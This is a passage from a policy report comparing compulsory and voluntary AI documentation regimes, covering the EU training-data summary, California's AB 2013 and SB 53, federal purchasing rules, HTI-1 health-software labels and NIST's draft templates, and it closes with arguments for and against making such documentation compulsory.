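The template is much vaguer about amounts. For text, a company ticks one of three boxes. The middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two companies could both tick it even if one had used 10,000 times as much text as the other. Neither competitors nor anyone else can learn much from such an answer.

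This summary resembles a datasheet's section on collection more than a full datasheet. Its template has no questions about who appears in the data, who labelled it or which uses to avoid. The AI Office can check whether a company has completed the template properly, but it doesn't examine individual works for copyright violations.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*,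 2025).

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler found them less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Makers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints and for reports from whistleblowers and downstream providers, who may notice missing or false answers before a regulator does.

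### California's two laws

California's AB 2013 and SB 53 both took effect on 1 January 2026, and both require public documents.

AB 2013 applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, or substantially modifies one, if the release was in 2022 or later. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on its website. The law lists 12 items to include, such as the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, the period of collection, any cleaning, and whether the data contains personal information. A datasheet covers most of these too. The law adds items on copyright, purchased or licensed data, and synthetic data, but omits consent, annotators' working conditions and unsuitable uses.

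The law has no standard form, so one developer can write a page where another writes a paragraph. It also sets no penalty and assigns no official to check the answers, although the state's Attorney General could probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair business practices. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets and violated its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

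SB 53 covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. By the time it releases such a model, a developer must publish a transparency report with the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The law explicitly allows developers to put this information in a system card or model card, so it largely requires what the biggest companies were already doing.

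SB 53 adds liability by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and letting the Attorney General seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a company large enough to have to publish the full report, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the published version, but must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the original for five years. The law doesn't require results broken down by sex, race or age, and its risk assessment rules cover disasters such as mass deaths rather than everyday errors.

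### Cards for federal buyers

The US government has added model cards to its purchasing rules for a purpose their inventors did not have in mind. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) implements President Trump's executive order against "woke AI", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

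Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report biased answers, and model, system or data cards. Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget, acknowledges that few vendors produce all three kinds of card. The memo sets no template for them, so a vendor can hand over whatever it has already published. Vought notes that cards often include a summary of training, known risks and scores on standard tests.

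An agency that wants more information can ask for the results of political bias tests, the model's hidden instructions, and any changes the vendor made to comply with another government's rules. Read literally, that last item covers changes made for California's rules as well as the EU's. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights.

The purchasing agency reads the documents and decides whether they are good enough. It should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that it can cancel the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This gives an agency more direct power than most readers of a model card have. But a reseller may be unable to get details from the company that made the model. The memo doesn't cover national security systems or models under free, open-source licences. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their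 procedures, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

### A nutrition label for health software

American hospitals use software to predict, for example, which patients are likely to develop sepsis. A 2023 rule, HTI-1, requires makers of certified health-record software to document the predictive tools they supply with it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes 31 "source attributes" covering how a developer built, tested and maintains each tool. California Attorney General (2026), a letter about the rule's future, compares these attributes to a nutrition label.

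This form kept much more of the model card than the EU's did. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), it includes intended use, out-of-scope use and descriptions of the training and test data, in plain language that users can read within the software. It also has fields for the tool's accuracy and fairness, both on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere. Comparing the two sets of results would help to expose a model that had learned to recognise one hospital's X-ray machine. But a developer can mark some items, including the results on data from elsewhere, as unavailable.

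Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the attributes should let the doctors and other staff who use the software judge for themselves whether a tool is fair, valid and safe. Certification bodies check that the software can display the information, but the rule sets no minimum accuracy. Certification is voluntary, but The National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, so a company that wants to sell software to hospitals has little choice but to get it certified.

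Developers had to supply the attributes by the end of 2024. In December 2025 the responsible agency, ONC, proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would withdraw them. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* page, the rule would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, and one of the revisions would remove the "model card" requirements entirely. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that the change would apply as soon as a final rule took effect. The Regulatory Review still described HTI-5 as a proposal in August 2026.

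Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* gives the agency's reasons as a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulation. Healthcare Dive adds that the agency considered some of the criteria it was cutting too burdensome for software companies. The lack of demonstrated utility is a weaker reason than it sounds, because the requirement had been in effect for less than a year, hardly long enough to measure any effect on patients. But supporters of the cards have no evidence that they help patients either. Withdrawing the rule would remove researchers' opportunity to compare hospitals that show the cards prominently with hospitals that put them behind several clicks.

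### NIST's zero draft

NIST, the US standards agency, writes early versions of standards, called "zero drafts", and passes them to the private committees that normally write standards. NIST's *Extended Outline*, published in September 2025, proposed a dataset template with six fields and a model template with eight. Most of the headings, such as intended use, composition, evaluation and maintenance, resemble those in datasheets and model cards. Appendices divided the fields into dozens of smaller ones, and NIST advised organisations to complete every field in the main templates.

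NIST left whole AI systems out of its standard because researchers had studied their documentation less thoroughly, but critics wanted them included. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the center, a campaign group, also asked for clearer advice on using the templates. Richards (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, urged NIST to base the standard on "operational realities".

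*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the full draft, followed in July 2026. It still excludes systems and defines a model as only its architecture and parameters. By that definition, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model, and the template has no natural place to document their different safeguards.

The draft is stricter than the outline about where information goes and more relaxed about how much there is. A creator who reports test results must put them in the evaluation field, which should make documents easier to compare. But the only required field in the basic templates is the one that identifies the dataset or model. Intended use and evaluation are both optional. A more detailed "default profile" recommends them for models without requiring them. Suppose a company publishes this:

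> **Model:** Harbour-7, version 1.0. A language model with 7 billion parameters that accepts and produces text.
> **Documentation version:** 1
> **Licence:** [link to the full terms]

This would be enough to conform to the default profile, apart from a few items that depend on circumstances, such as a planned retirement date. The company could then truthfully advertise that its documentation met the standard without publishing any error rates.

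Amironesei and Dunietz wanted the basic templates to suit every kind of organisation. Industries can write stricter profiles, which may make an optional field compulsory but can't relax a required one. A medical profile, for example, could demand results by age and illness. The standard's usefulness will depend heavily on whether anybody writes such profiles. The default profile for datasets improves on the original datasheet in at least one way, by adding a recommended field for how the creators checked the document's accuracy, which may name who reviewed it and when. Such a review might have caught the arithmetic mistakes in the datasheets for Labeled Faces in the Wild and BookCorpus.

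ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gave 16 September as the deadline for comments. NIST plans to revise the draft and send it to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. Any resulting standard would be voluntary. The word "shall" in the draft means only that a document must include the item to claim conformity. Few public cards come close to conforming, since many failed even a lenient comparison with the draft's headings.

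### Who sees what

| Document | Writer | Reader | Check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Annex IV file | Provider of a high-risk system | Regulators; outside assessors for some systems | Mostly the provider, with regulators able to inspect | Begins December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Makers of general-purpose models that signed the code | Regulators on request; downstream providers get part of it | AI Office | Enforceable, with older models due by August 2027 |
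| EU training summary | All makers of general-purpose models | Everyone | AI Office | Same dates |
| AB 2013 summary | Developers of generative AI offered in California | Everyone | No designated checker | In force |
| SB 53 report | Developers of frontier models | Everyone, with some details removed | Attorney General can sue | In force |
| Cards for federal agencies | Vendors of language models | The agency, and often the public | The agency | In force until December 2027 |
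| HTI-1 source attributes | Makers of certified health software | Clinical staff | Certification bodies check the display | Withdrawal proposed; not final in August 2026 |
| NIST templates | Anyone who chooses to | Everyone | Nobody | Draft; comments closed in September 2026 |

A restricted document can include things no company would publish, such as an unfixed weakness or a list of paid data suppliers, but it is useful only if an official has the time and skill to read it. Many more people can criticise a public document, but companies write it with competitors and copyright lawyers in mind. NIST accepts this trade-off in its draft, which advises organisations to expect their internal records to be more thorough than anything they release.

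### Should documentation be compulsory?

Voluntary documentation lets the least careful companies stay silent, as xAI and Midjourney largely did in the 2025 transparency index. A buyer can't compare two products if only one maker has disclosed the relevant information. Compulsory forms could fix this if their fields are specific. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information but doesn't standardise how they do it. The EU has standard ranges for reporting token counts, but they are so broad that the answers lose most of their value.

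A legal duty can also expose a company to fines for lying. Consumer law already forbids deceptive claims, including those in a voluntary model card, but it rarely requires a company to mention a test it never ran. An official form can at least reveal that omission, and the EU can fine a company that gives the AI Office false answers. Someone still has to check the answers, and the amount of computing power used is easier to verify than an account of how carefully a team considered bias.

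Opponents reply that when documentation is compulsory, developers may do only the minimum needed to satisfy the regulator, and the reflection that Gebru and colleagues hoped for could disappear. This objection is persuasive for open questions about values and possible harms, which are hard to answer well under threat of a fine. It is much weaker for facts such as which languages a company tested, because a developer can report those without much reflection.

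Documentation rules burden some developers more than others. Bender and Friedman imagined a strict standard driving researchers from poorer regions out of publishing, and a rule that applied to everyone who uploads a small model could do similar damage. Large companies have a weaker case against such rules, since many published new information in 2024 because the index's researchers asked for it. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which seems a sensible way to divide the burden.

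Trade secrets are the hardest objection to dismiss, because a detailed account of training data can help a competitor as much as a customer. The EU form has companies give the secret parts only to a regulator, which is reasonable. But it goes too far in treating checks for bias as something downstream providers don't need to see. A hospital mostly needs results, such as error rates by language or age. These reveal very little about how a company built its model, which is where the case for secrecy is strongest, and anyone with access to the model could measure them anyway.
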